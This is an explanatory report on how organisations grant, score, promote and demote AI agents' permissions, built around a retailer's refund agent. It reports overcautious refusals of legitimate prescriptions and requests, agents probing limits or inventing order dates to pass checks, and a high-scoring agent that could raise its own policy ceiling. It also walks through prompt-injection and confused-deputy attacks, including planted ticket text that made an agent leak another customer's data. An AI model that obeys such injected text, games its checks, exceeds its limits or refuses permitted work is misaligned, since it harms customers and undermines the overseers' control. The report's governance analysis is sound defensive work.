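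Accounts also differ on what the number 250 refers to. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* agrees that it means patients, while Drug Topics (2026) says it means requests. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, describes 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals per category of medication. Spread over 191 drugs, 250 patients come to little more than one per drug, which is almost no evidence about any particular drug, whereas 250 in each class would give every class a usable record.

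Seven months after the pilot began, it was still in its first phase, so it had not bypassed the test for promotion. In April, the state's medical licensing board had called for the programme's immediate suspension.

Physicians considered 31% of the refusals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This may well help patients, but it would produce a new version of the system, and the cases physicians had already reviewed would come from the old one. The count of reviewed cases should then start again, at least for the drugs the change affects.

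### A trust score that moves with each action

Gates are occasional, whereas software can update a score continuously. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* presents free software that scores each agent from 0 to 1,000, on the reasoning that agents change too often for a fixed division into trusted and untrusted. On a Microsoft engineering blog, mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, explains how the score places an agent in one of four "rings", an idea borrowed from the privilege levels in computer processors. A Japanese tutorial by volunteers at Microsoft, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, uses slightly different cut-offs:

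| Ring | Score on the blog | Score in the tutorial | Access, according to the blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | 900 or more | Everything, including changes to policies |
| 1 | 700–899 | 700–899 | Elevated tools and coordination of other agents |
| 2 | 400–699 | 500–699 | Standard tools within the agent's assigned scope |
| 3 | Below 400 | Below 500 | Read-only work in a sandbox |

The blog post states that new agents start in Ring 3 and must earn promotion, but in the tutorial a new agent's default score is 500, which puts it in Ring 2 under either set of cut-offs. A company that accepted the default would give an untested agent standard tool access. The tutorial starts an agent in Ring 3 by manually setting its score to 300. The blog post covers an earlier version of the toolkit, so the default may have changed. Either way, the retailer should set the starting score itself and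 check that a new agent cannot pay a refund.

In the tutorial's demonstration, the program lowers an agent's score from 500 to 350, and the agent's next request for a weather report fails, as intended. But the printed output shows that the weather tool ran and rejected the request itself, because the programmer had written a second check inside it. The policy engine let the call through despite its rule against agents below 500, probably because an earlier rule allows everyone to use the weather tool. Under the same policy, a refund tool without its own check might have issued the refund.

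The score also looks more objective than it is, because the company has to decide what counts as normal behaviour. In the tutorial, the programmer's code raises a new agent to 500 after a period of normal behaviour and deducts 150 or 200 points for an anomaly. Another part of the toolkit restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions break policy, which at 200 actions a day means the third violation. But paying $300 on a false claim breaks no policy, so an agent could approve every fraudulent claim it received and never trigger the restriction.

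An agent's score also falls when it receives no positive signals for a while. This makes some sense because customers and products change while an agent is idle, even if the agent does not. But a refund agent that works only during the January rush would return each year with a low score and need the most supervision when the clerks are busiest.

The top ring is harder to justify because an agent with a score of 900 can modify policies, so a refund agent with a good enough record could raise its own $500 ceiling. Companies can redefine the rings and cut-offs, and the retailer should remove the power to modify policies from every ring.

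### Five scores and a human decision

The draft by Sato avoids relying on a single number, because an agent that finishes its tasks but is overconfident needs different treatment from one that is well calibrated but often has to undo its work. It gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, and weights them by default as follows when it combines them into a summary:

- **Self-assessment (30%):** whether the agent's stated confidence matches the system's decisions to permit or deny its actions.
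- **Judgment (25%):** whether it asks for help at the right moments.
- **Effectiveness (20%):** how often its sessions reach their goal.
- **Precision (15%):** how rarely it has to reverse its own actions.
- **Adaptability (10%):** how it responds when the system denies an action.

Every score starts at 0.5. When the agent is inactive, its scores move back towards 0.5, with the gap halving after 30 to 60 days. The system recommends a promotion when all five scores meet the company's thresholds, each covers at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and nothing strongly negative has happened in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the promotion, and the company cannot switch this requirement off.

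The requirement protects the agent's permission ceiling, but access beneath the ceiling can grow without a new approval. In one of Sato's examples, a policy lets an agent read health data once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgment score reaches 0.70. Humans retain control because a person wrote the policy and set the ceiling, but nobody reviews the particular agent when it reaches those scores.

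Like Microsoft's 1% rule, the self-assessment score misses errors that nobody discovers. An agent that confidently pays a false $300 claim gets a strongly positive mark because the system permits the payment, so it looks more trustworthy unless somebody discovers the fraud. Its effectiveness score may also rise, because the session reached its goal.

Sato's worked example, a booking agent, also shows how easily an exact score can mislead. After ten sessions, the agent has reversed one action out of 47 and has a precision score of 0.90, but the draft's formula gives 0.57 with its default settings. After 30 sessions, the agent has a judgment score of 0.88, which the example treats as based on more than 20 sessions, even though the agent has asked for help only three times. A manager who saw "0.88 over 30 sessions" would probably assume there was far more evidence.

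Sato's draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. Its stated expiry date was 24 November 2026, so a company that wants to build on it should first look for a newer version.

### Rewarding an agent for trying again

The adaptability score could encourage agents to probe the rules. When the system denies an action, it explains what would have to change for approval. An agent that then retries and succeeds in the same session earns a positive mark, while an agent that stops earns a neutral one.

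Suppose the refund agent requests a refund on an order that is 120 days old, and the system denies it because of the 90-day limit. If the agent had misread the date, correcting it deserves credit. But in AWS's example policy the model supplies the order date, so the agent could invent a date 80 days ago, get the refund approved and earn the same credit. Splitting a $600 refund into two payments of $300 would probably count as adapting too.

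The self-assessment score does little to discourage this. A denial lowers it only if the agent declared a confidence of 0.6 or more, so an agent can declare 0.5 and test a limit without penalty. If its second attempt succeeds, it gains in the adaptability score. Sato concludes that agents gain nothing by declaring low confidence on purpose, because the denial is neutral, but this is true only of the self-assessment score.

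This matters even if an agent has no information about the score. If the retailer promotes the agents with the best scores, and its developers adjust prompts to raise those scores, agents that push against limits will tend to advance faster than those that accept a refusal. An agent that never breaks a rule receives no denials, so its adaptability score presumably stays at 0.5, and it can't be promoted if the threshold is higher.

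Asking for help can also count against an agent. If it escalates a case urgently and nobody answers in time, its judgment score receives a strongly negative mark, which rules out a promotion recommendation for 30 days. The refund agent that correctly asks for a clerk at 3 a.m. would be worse off than one that guessed. An escalation that a person approves in less than 30 seconds counts as trivial, so a hasty clerk can also lower the agent's score.

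These faults are fairly easy to fix. The retailer could give the agent credit for stopping after a denial or passing the case to a clerk, and count a retry as a success only after a person confirms that it corrected a real mistake. If a request goes unanswered at night, the retailer should change the clerks' rota and leave the agent's record unchanged.

### What an organisation is prepared to answer for

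An organisation can set an agent's level by how much accountability the organisation will accept, instead of by the agent's record. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, describe this method in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Assessors first rate what the agent is capable of, which fixes the highest level they may consider. They then choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. At the lowest level, a person starts each task and corrects any errors directly. If even that is too risky, the company should redesign the system.

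ExxonMobil runs two systems one autonomy level below what they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job alone, but a person supervises it because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

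Under this approach, an agent might deserve more freedom even though nothing about the agent has changed. If the payment provider began to let the retailer cancel refunds within an hour, a mistake would cost less and the established agent could safely pay larger refunds. The weak point is the word "acceptable", which ExxonMobil defines with its own risk questionnaires. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no incident rates, so the examples mainly show that a large company can apply it.

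A company can examine its own agents in this way, but not a customer's shopping agent. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for cases where agents come from different developers. They define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. A developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with evidence that the agent never exceeds a particular level. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, prompt, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate.

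Under a proposed certificate scheme, testers would find an agent's level by first letting it work alone, then adding human help until it succeeded often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not how much damage it does when it fails. The certificate would also describe how often the agent consults its user. A shopping agent's user is the customer, so an agent that asks for approval at every step could still file false claims for a dishonest customer, and the retailer would have to review the claims anyway.

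### Tests before deployment, reviews between stages

Simulation can provide evidence about an agent before it has a track record. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes generating test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules. An agent that passes at least 95% of them could go into production. One that passes between 80% and 95% would need a person's approval, and the system would block any agent that scores lower. Agents with more autonomy would face more scenarios and a higher pass mark, which Tuan and Sanyal compare to the risk-proportional oversight in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework. The resulting certificate would cover one exact version of the agent.

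Simulation can find the causes of errors that a short trial would not explain. Tuan and Sanyal ran an anti-money-laundering agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened customers alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation then showed that the cause was a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

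Their larger experiment, which compared four ways of generating tests for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology, is less encouraging. The best method covered 48% of the regulatory requirements on their checklist. Depending on the method, the tests caught between 40% and 57% of the 25 faults planted in agents. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and nobody has yet checked that mark against real incidents. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform.

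If the new agent passes such a test, the retailer should become only moderately more confident in it. If the retailer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent has a serious fault, and the tests would catch half of such faults, the chance after a pass is still about 18%.

OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a small group of staff tried out a model trained for long-running tasks. It failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Limited use by staff had served the purpose of a promotion stage, which is to expose problems while few people depend on the model.

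By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the model stays in a sandbox during research, staff use comes with alignment tests and close monitoring, and release adds protection against misuse by the public. These reviews concern a model and how many people can use it, while the retailer wants to decide how often one agent needs a clerk. The same principle also applies to the retailer's agent, because each stage produces evidence that the previous one could not.

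OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal to work towards. A retailer could write a one-page version for each promotion, explaining why the agent is ready, so that the person who signs it has something specific to challenge.

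### A promotion test for the refund agents

The retailer could combine the more useful parts of these schemes into four steps. The table assumes that the clerk catches 80% of errors, a rate the retailer checks by adding some bad requests to the queue. It also assumes that a wrong refund loses the whole amount.

| Step | The agent may pay alone | Evidence it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A pass on simulated complaints, including some with hidden instructions |
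| 2 | Up to $50 | 75 clean approvals |
| 3 | Up to $300 | 450 clean approvals |
| 4 | Up to $500 | 750 clean approvals |

An approval counts as clean only if the refund still looks right a month later, which allows time for fraud to surface. For the third and fourth steps, a good share of the approvals should involve refunds close to the new limit, because small claims attract less determined fraud. Someone outside the team that built the agent signs off on each promotion. The promotion applies only to the version of the agent that qualified for it.

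By this test, the established agent's 200 clean sessions would put it on the second step if a clerk approved each refund in those sessions. It could then pay $50 without approval, but the $300 refund would still go to the clerk.

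## Reducing or resetting permissions when conditions change

A promotion applies only to the version of an agent that earned it, but the agent's name can stay the same through many versions. Suppose the established refund agent now has 750 clean approvals and pays refunds of up to $500 on its own. If its vendor then updates the model and someone on the support team edits the prompt, the agent will still be labeled "tested", although nobody has seen the new combination of model and prompt pay a refund.

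Changes like these have surprised the companies that build the models. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company's tests looked good and a small trial group liked the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. Returning everyone to the old version took about 24 hours.

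An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes in the software around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to write less. In one evaluation, the instruction alone reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the bug had passed human and automated code reviews.

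### How much of a record survives a change

After a change, the retailer can let the agent's record carry over, discount it, or treat it as void. If the retailer discounts the record, the agent can still issue refunds without review, but only smaller ones than before. If the retailer treats the record as void, the agent goes back to asking a clerk about every refund. The retailer still keeps the log, which may help explain later errors.

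| What changes | The agent's record |
|---|---|
| Its name, its owner or the server it runs on | Carries over |
| A limit, which the retailer lowers | Carries over |
| The wording of its prompt | Discounted, or void if the edit changes which refunds to pay |
| The model, through a vendor's minor update | Discounted |
| The model, through a switch to a different one | Void |
| Its tools, when it gains one | Void for the new tool, discounted for the rest |
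| Its tools, when it loses one | Discounted |
| Its memory, as it grows or after a reset | Discounted |
| Its subagents or teammates | Void for the work they share |
| Its customers, products or typical frauds | Void for the cases affected |

Losing a tool is on the list because an agent that can no longer look up a delivery date, for example, may guess it. Switching to a different model voids the record because models differ so much, as Gray Swan's cheating rates showed.

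Even a better model gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models. On one set of coding problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and their replacements failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, that would identify these cases in advance, but none worked for every task and every update.

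Larger models can be steadier when updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often an update turned correct judgments about search results into wrong ones. With one prompt, the rate was only 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, but a different prompt produced much higher rates for nearly all model families.

If an update caused the agent to mishandle 2.3% of the refunds it used to get right, the retailer's review formula would send every refund above about $109 back to the clerk. An error rate from grading search results may not apply to paying refunds, so the retailer should measure its own.

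The same version name does not guarantee the same behaviour either. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper attributes this to an unannounced change to the vendor's infrastructure, though ordinary randomness in the model's output could also explain it.

Editing an agent's prompt can matter as much as changing its model. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 31% of interactions under a neutral prompt and 73% under one that stressed safety. Removing safety language from a prompt could presumably lower the rate. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a customer service agent whose team replaced a structured instruction with a looser one. The agent got significantly worse at looking up accounts, which caused errors in its later steps, and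 the team reversed the edit within hours.

An agent's record is also weak evidence of how it will use a tool it has never had. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two small, older models on the same prompts with and without working tools. The models refused to break the rules when they had no tools, but often broke them when they did.

### Working out the discount

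The retailer can estimate the discount by running past complaints through the new version, with the payment tool disconnected, and comparing the results with the old version's. *RADE* (2026) defines a drift statistic for this purpose:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the outcome a version chooses for it, such as paying, refusing or asking a clerk. D is the chance that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request. The new version can be wrong only where the old version was wrong or where the two differ, so its error rate is at most the old version's error rate plus D.

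Suppose the retailer replays 1,000 complaints and every outcome matches. By the rule of three, D is at most about 0.3%. The agent's 750 clean approvals, with a clerk who catches 80% of errors, limit the old error rate to 0.5%. The new version's error rate is then at most 0.8%, which supports unreviewed refunds of up to about $310. The agent drops from the $500 step to the $300 step until it collects more approvals. (Adding two 95% bounds leaves about 90% confidence in the total.)

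If 20 outcomes differ, a clerk has to inspect only those 20, and some may be improvements. The retailer should also compare payment amounts, because two versions can both decide to pay but choose different amounts. It should first run the old version twice to find out how often its outcomes differ between runs. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh cases, because tests on old complaints cannot show how the new version handles a kind of fraud that none of them contain.

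### Changes that build up with use

An agent with a memory changes even when nobody edits it, and its own successes can cause the change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents store lessons from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. On a set of web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of the harmful requests without the stored lessons and 23% with them. GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%.

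The content of the lessons seems to have changed the rates, since they stayed at 17% and 38% when Zhao and colleagues padded the prompt to the same length with ordinary instructions. The lessons described how to complete tasks but rarely covered when to refuse them. An agent that remembers 750 paid refunds may likewise become more likely to pay the next one.

Rates did not recover with further use. Also storing refusals reduced the harm but made agents refuse legitimate requests. In an earlier experiment, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that a coding agent with accumulated memory carried out 20.6% of harmful requests, up from 0.6%.

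Long sessions can erase rules too. When a conversation grows too long, the software around the model usually replaces the older part with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a spending limit. No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after one summary the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. They broke company-specific rules far more often than general safety norms, which models tend to follow without instruction. Violations did not rise for rules in the system message, which the software preserves. The gateway's $500 limit avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model's context.

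When an agent keeps its memory through a model upgrade, neither its old record nor a test of the new model shows how the upgraded agent will behave. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through shopping and travel tasks and let the new model read its predecessor's history. A strong model that inherited a weak model's history mentioned budgets and checked its work almost as rarely as the weak model had. It also completed fewer tasks than when it worked from its own history, even when both histories contained the same successes and failures.

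Summarising the history when one model replaced another made the new model imitate the old one less. The summaries helped strong models that took over from weak ones, but hurt weak models that took over from strong ones because they lost good examples to copy. The retailer should therefore test an upgraded agent with its real memory loaded.

The new model may also misread the old one's notes. When Goyal and Ray (2026) swapped two small open models in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, accuracy on inherited notes rose about 10 percentage points in one direction and fell about 13 in the other. Rewriting the notes without the original history never restored 90% of the new model's performance with its own notes. With the original history, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The retailer should therefore keep the raw complaints as well as the agent's notes about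 them.

Nobody has established how often an agent needs retesting. *Agent Drift* (2026) puts the typical onset of drift at 73 interactions, but that figure comes from a simulation. Microsoft's toolkit and Sato's draft reduce scores over time, which is simple but ignores whether anything has changed. The retailer could test its own agent for drift directly by replaying the same complaints every month.

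### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

With dozens of agents, somebody has to keep track of which permissions depend on which evidence. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system (ACCA) that does this in five steps:

1. A responsible person or organisation sets the permission ceiling.
2. The system checks whether each piece of evidence is valid and whether it applies to the present situation.
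3. Evidence that passes both checks supports claims, such as "this model is reliable enough for live trading".
4. The company's policy turns the supported claims into permissions, which can never exceed the ceiling.
5. If the permissions change in either direction, the system raises their version number by one.

A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ) are both true, where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. After the retailer replaces the model, the log of 750 approvals remains valid because those approvals happened, but it no longer applies because a different model earned them. If an auditor found that the clerk had approved refunds without reading them, the log would be invalid even though the agent had not changed.

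In Shajari's main example, a trading agent's order passes every check under version 41 of the agent's permissions and joins a queue. Before the order reaches the market, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. ACCA's enforcement point compares the version numbers at execution and rejects the order because it was approved under version 41. A program that treated the queued order as already approved would send it anyway. If the company allows a second attempt, the order must pass every check again under the new limit.

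In this example, the unchanged policy produced a lower limit because the evidence had changed. The version number also addresses stale tokens.

Shajari tested the idea with a simulated broker. When the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered, the system cut its order limit from $10,000 to $1,000, withdrew live trading and required a person's approval. The system restored the permissions when normal conditions returned. An irrelevant change to a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. In another test, the system rejected an order from version 1 after version 2 had taken effect, before the order reached the broker.

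The size of the cut still depends on the company's policy. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy lowered the order limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

The tests used controlled scenarios in a single domain, and the system reacted only to declared dependencies. If nobody at the retailer records that the approvals depend on the prompt, an edit to the prompt will not lower the agent's permissions. The tests also did not cover a change that arrives between the last check and the payment. Catching such a change requires the payment provider to check the version as it accepts the refund.

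### A rule that reacts to speed

A company could also let a continuously updated score set an agent's level. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule called TRAP (Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy), which combines three measurements between 0 and 1:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score corresponds to one of six levels. Below 0.20 it supports level 0, and it supports one level more at each of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The agent's actual level then moves by asymmetric rules:

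- **Down:** if the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent drops immediately to the level the new score supports.
- **Up:** if the score stays at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band for three steps in a row, the agent rises by one level.
- **Otherwise:** the level stays the same.

For example, an agent with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20 has a score of 0.35 + 0.225 − 0.04 = 0.535, which supports level 3. If something then goes wrong and the measurements change to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, the score becomes 0.20 + 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.24. Because the score has fallen by 0.295 in one step, the agent drops to level 1 at once.

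Regaining permissions is harder than losing them. Moving from level 1 to level 2 takes three scores of at least 0.40, and moving to level 3 takes three of at least 0.55. If the agent returns to its old score of 0.535, it stays at level 2. No agent can be promoted to level 5, because that requires a score of 0.85 and perfect measurements give only 0.80.

Now suppose the same agent gets worse gradually, losing 0.05 at each step:

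| Step | Score | Level the score supports | Level TRAP gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.535 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.485 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.335 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.235 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.185 | 0 | 3 |

After six steps, the score is lower than it was after the sudden fall, but the agent is still at level 3. TRAP never triggered because no single drop exceeded 0.10.

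Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which waits for three steps in both directions, on 100 simulated histories. When conditions worsened suddenly, TRAP cut the agent's level immediately, while the symmetric rule did so two intervals later. Once conditions improved, TRAP first raised the level again after 10.72 intervals on average, against 17.14 for the symmetric rule. This advantage came from about a third of the histories. One likely reason is that TRAP had sometimes dropped the agent further, and the first step up from a lower level requires a lower score.

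The result reversed when Shihab and colleagues made the decline gradual. With the same deterioration spread over 5 to 20 intervals, TRAP left the agent with more authority than its score supported for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. All the measurements were artificial and involved no real agent, so the exact figures matter less than the flaw, which follows directly from TRAP's rule.

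A safer rule would respond both to a sharp fall and to a score that stays too low. Shihab and colleagues suggest this combination but have not tested it. If the rule also lowered the level after three consecutive scores below the agent's band, the agent in the table would drop to level 2 at step 3 and level 1 at step 6. The retailer should likewise compare this month's error rate with both last month's rate and the rate at promotion. Otherwise, it might miss an error rate that rises slightly every month.

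### When only the surroundings change

An agent's record can stop applying even if the agent hasn't changed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose.

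Teams of agents made worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about one point with the older Sonnet 4.6. But when recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's record, or even from the same model's teamwork on a different task.

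Much of the gap between the single agent and teams on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but a smaller share on the news task.

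Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and designed the tasks to force a conflict between safety and cost, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

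The refund agent earned its 750 approvals by handling whole complaints alone. If the retailer now gives the fraud check to a second agent and the address check to a third, the refund agent may act as if another agent has already looked for problems. In Shajari's terms, its record is valid but does not apply to the new arrangement. The clerk should review the team's refunds from the start, and the retailer should name one agent that must check the whole case and can stop the payment.

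### A procedure for demotion

The retailer should lower the refund agent's permissions when it learns of a change, without waiting to see whether the change did any harm, because spot checks can take days to reveal a problem. Suppose the agent pays 100 refunds a day, a clerk checks one in 20 and catches 80% of the errors in that sample, and an update raises the error rate to 5%. On average, the clerk will catch the first error after five days, by which time the agent will have paid about 25 wrong refunds.

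| Trigger | Immediate response | What restores the level |
|---|---|---|
| A planned change to the agent | Apply the discount, or review every refund if the record is void | A replay of old and fresh complaints, then new approvals |
| A change nobody planned | Suspend the agent | An exact return to the old version, or the same tests as for a planned change |
| A severe error, or obedience to hidden instructions | Suspend the agent | A known cause, a fix, a test that reproduces the failure, then a full set of new approvals |
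| An error rate too high for the agent's step | Move it down to a step its record supports | Enough approvals to qualify again |
| New surroundings | Review the refunds affected | Clean approvals in the new surroundings |

*Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about vendors' model updates, requiring immediate suspension after every new version and allowing no exceptions for the most important agents. That is sensible for an agent that changes suppliers' bank details, but the retailer can usually keep a refund agent working and have a clerk approve each payment.

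Software should lower permissions automatically, because lowering them by mistake wastes only some of the clerk's time. A person should approve every increase. Shajari adds that an agent may ask for more authority but must not judge whether there is enough evidence to grant it.

The retailer also has to deal with work in progress. If the agent has started a payment, the retailer should let it finish and record it on the order, since stopping after the payment but before the record could lead to a second refund. Refunds that the agent has approved but not yet paid should go to the clerk, and the gateway should reject any that arrive under the old version of the agent's permissions. The retailer should also stop tasks that the agent has passed to other agents. A clerk should then check the refunds paid since the change. At 100 refunds a day and $2 a check, checking five days of refunds would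 cost $1,000.

The retailer should then update the agent's credentials by replacing the old label with the new one, cancelling existing tokens, and applying the new limits to any separate user account or API key the agent holds. It should keep the agent's identity so that the record stays attached. It needs to issue new secret keys only if somebody may have copied the old ones. It can then check whether the demotion has worked by having the agent attempt an unapproved refund on a dummy order.

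The evidence needed to restore an agent's permission level depends on why the agent lost it. After a model change, the quickest way to restore the level is to return to the old version, because its track record then applies again. This works only if the retailer also restores the old memory. Otherwise the old model would read notes that the new one wrote and might copy its behavior.

If the agent made one ordinary error and hasn't changed since, the error stays in its record. It would need about 1,190 approvals in total to pay $500 refunds on its own again, compared with 750 if its record were clean. If the retailer has fixed the cause with a new prompt, the agent is now a new version. The discount then has to account for both the error and the fix, because an edit that stops one kind of mistake can introduce another.

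## Checking the action as well as the agent

Suppose the established refund agent has 750 clean approvals, runs the version that earned them and carries an up-to-date label. Its record puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on its error rate, but only for complaints like those it has already handled. That rate is an average, and a single request can cause harm. A dishonest customer would do better to find an unusual complaint that the agent gets wrong every time, then send it again.

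*Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance published in August, gives an example of this. A support agent reads a ticket in which a line below the customer's question tells it to look up a different customer's account and include the details in its reply. The agent complies. It has authenticated correctly, called an interface it was allowed to call and returned data it was allowed to read. Its permission covers the whole customer table because the company copied that permission from an existing role for a two-week pilot and nobody narrowed it afterwards.

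The example is hypothetical, and Borah works for Akto, which sells security for agents. But researchers at General Analysis have demonstrated something very similar on Supabase, a database service. As Willison (2025) describes it, a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets, and Cursor's credential bypasses the rules on which rows a user may see. Instructions in a ticket can then make the agent copy private data into a field the attacker can read.

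Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that no customer has reported such a leak. The company had experimented with classifiers and had tried adding warnings to query results, telling the model not to follow commands in the data. Both reduced the risk without removing it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Both cases are prompt injection. Developers put their own instructions and outside text into a single prompt, then rely on the model to keep the two apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) explains why this is unreliable. A database can treat a customer's input strictly as data, so no wording will make it run as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions.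 Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in outside text, but David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent it completely and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the source of the phrase, recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the output file, the compiler overwrote it.

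The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate whose it was using. The support agent has the same problem when it uses the company's authority to follow a customer's instruction.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the situation exactly. If R is the set of permitted pairs of users (or agents) and resources, an agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and

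(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

In other words, the agent has permission to open a resource that the user isn't allowed to open. On-behalf-of access prevents many such cases because the agent acts with the user's permissions. It would not help if a clerk who is allowed to read every account asked the agent to work through the day's tickets. The clerk and the agent would both have permission, and only the customer who wrote the hidden line would lack it.

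The permissions that matter are therefore those of whoever wrote the text. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the party whose information it is processing, a rule taken from an online discussion. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly want each decision to depend on both who delegated the authority and where the content behind the action came from.

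Hardy's own solution was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Similarly, the retailer could give the agent a handle for one customer's orders when that customer's complaint arrives, and build a look-up tool that accepts only such handles. An instruction to read somebody else's account would fail because the agent would have no handle for it. Borah similarly argues that if the support agent had held a token good for a single look-up, the attack would have left an anomaly in the log and disclosed nothing.

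A handle cannot stop customers from talking the agent into undeserved refunds on their own orders, because the agent must be able to refund those orders.

### How often attacks succeed

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective prompt injection attacks now resemble the tricks swindlers use on people. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and told the reader's AI assistant that it had "full authorization" to process employee profiles. The attack worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss attacks like this because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

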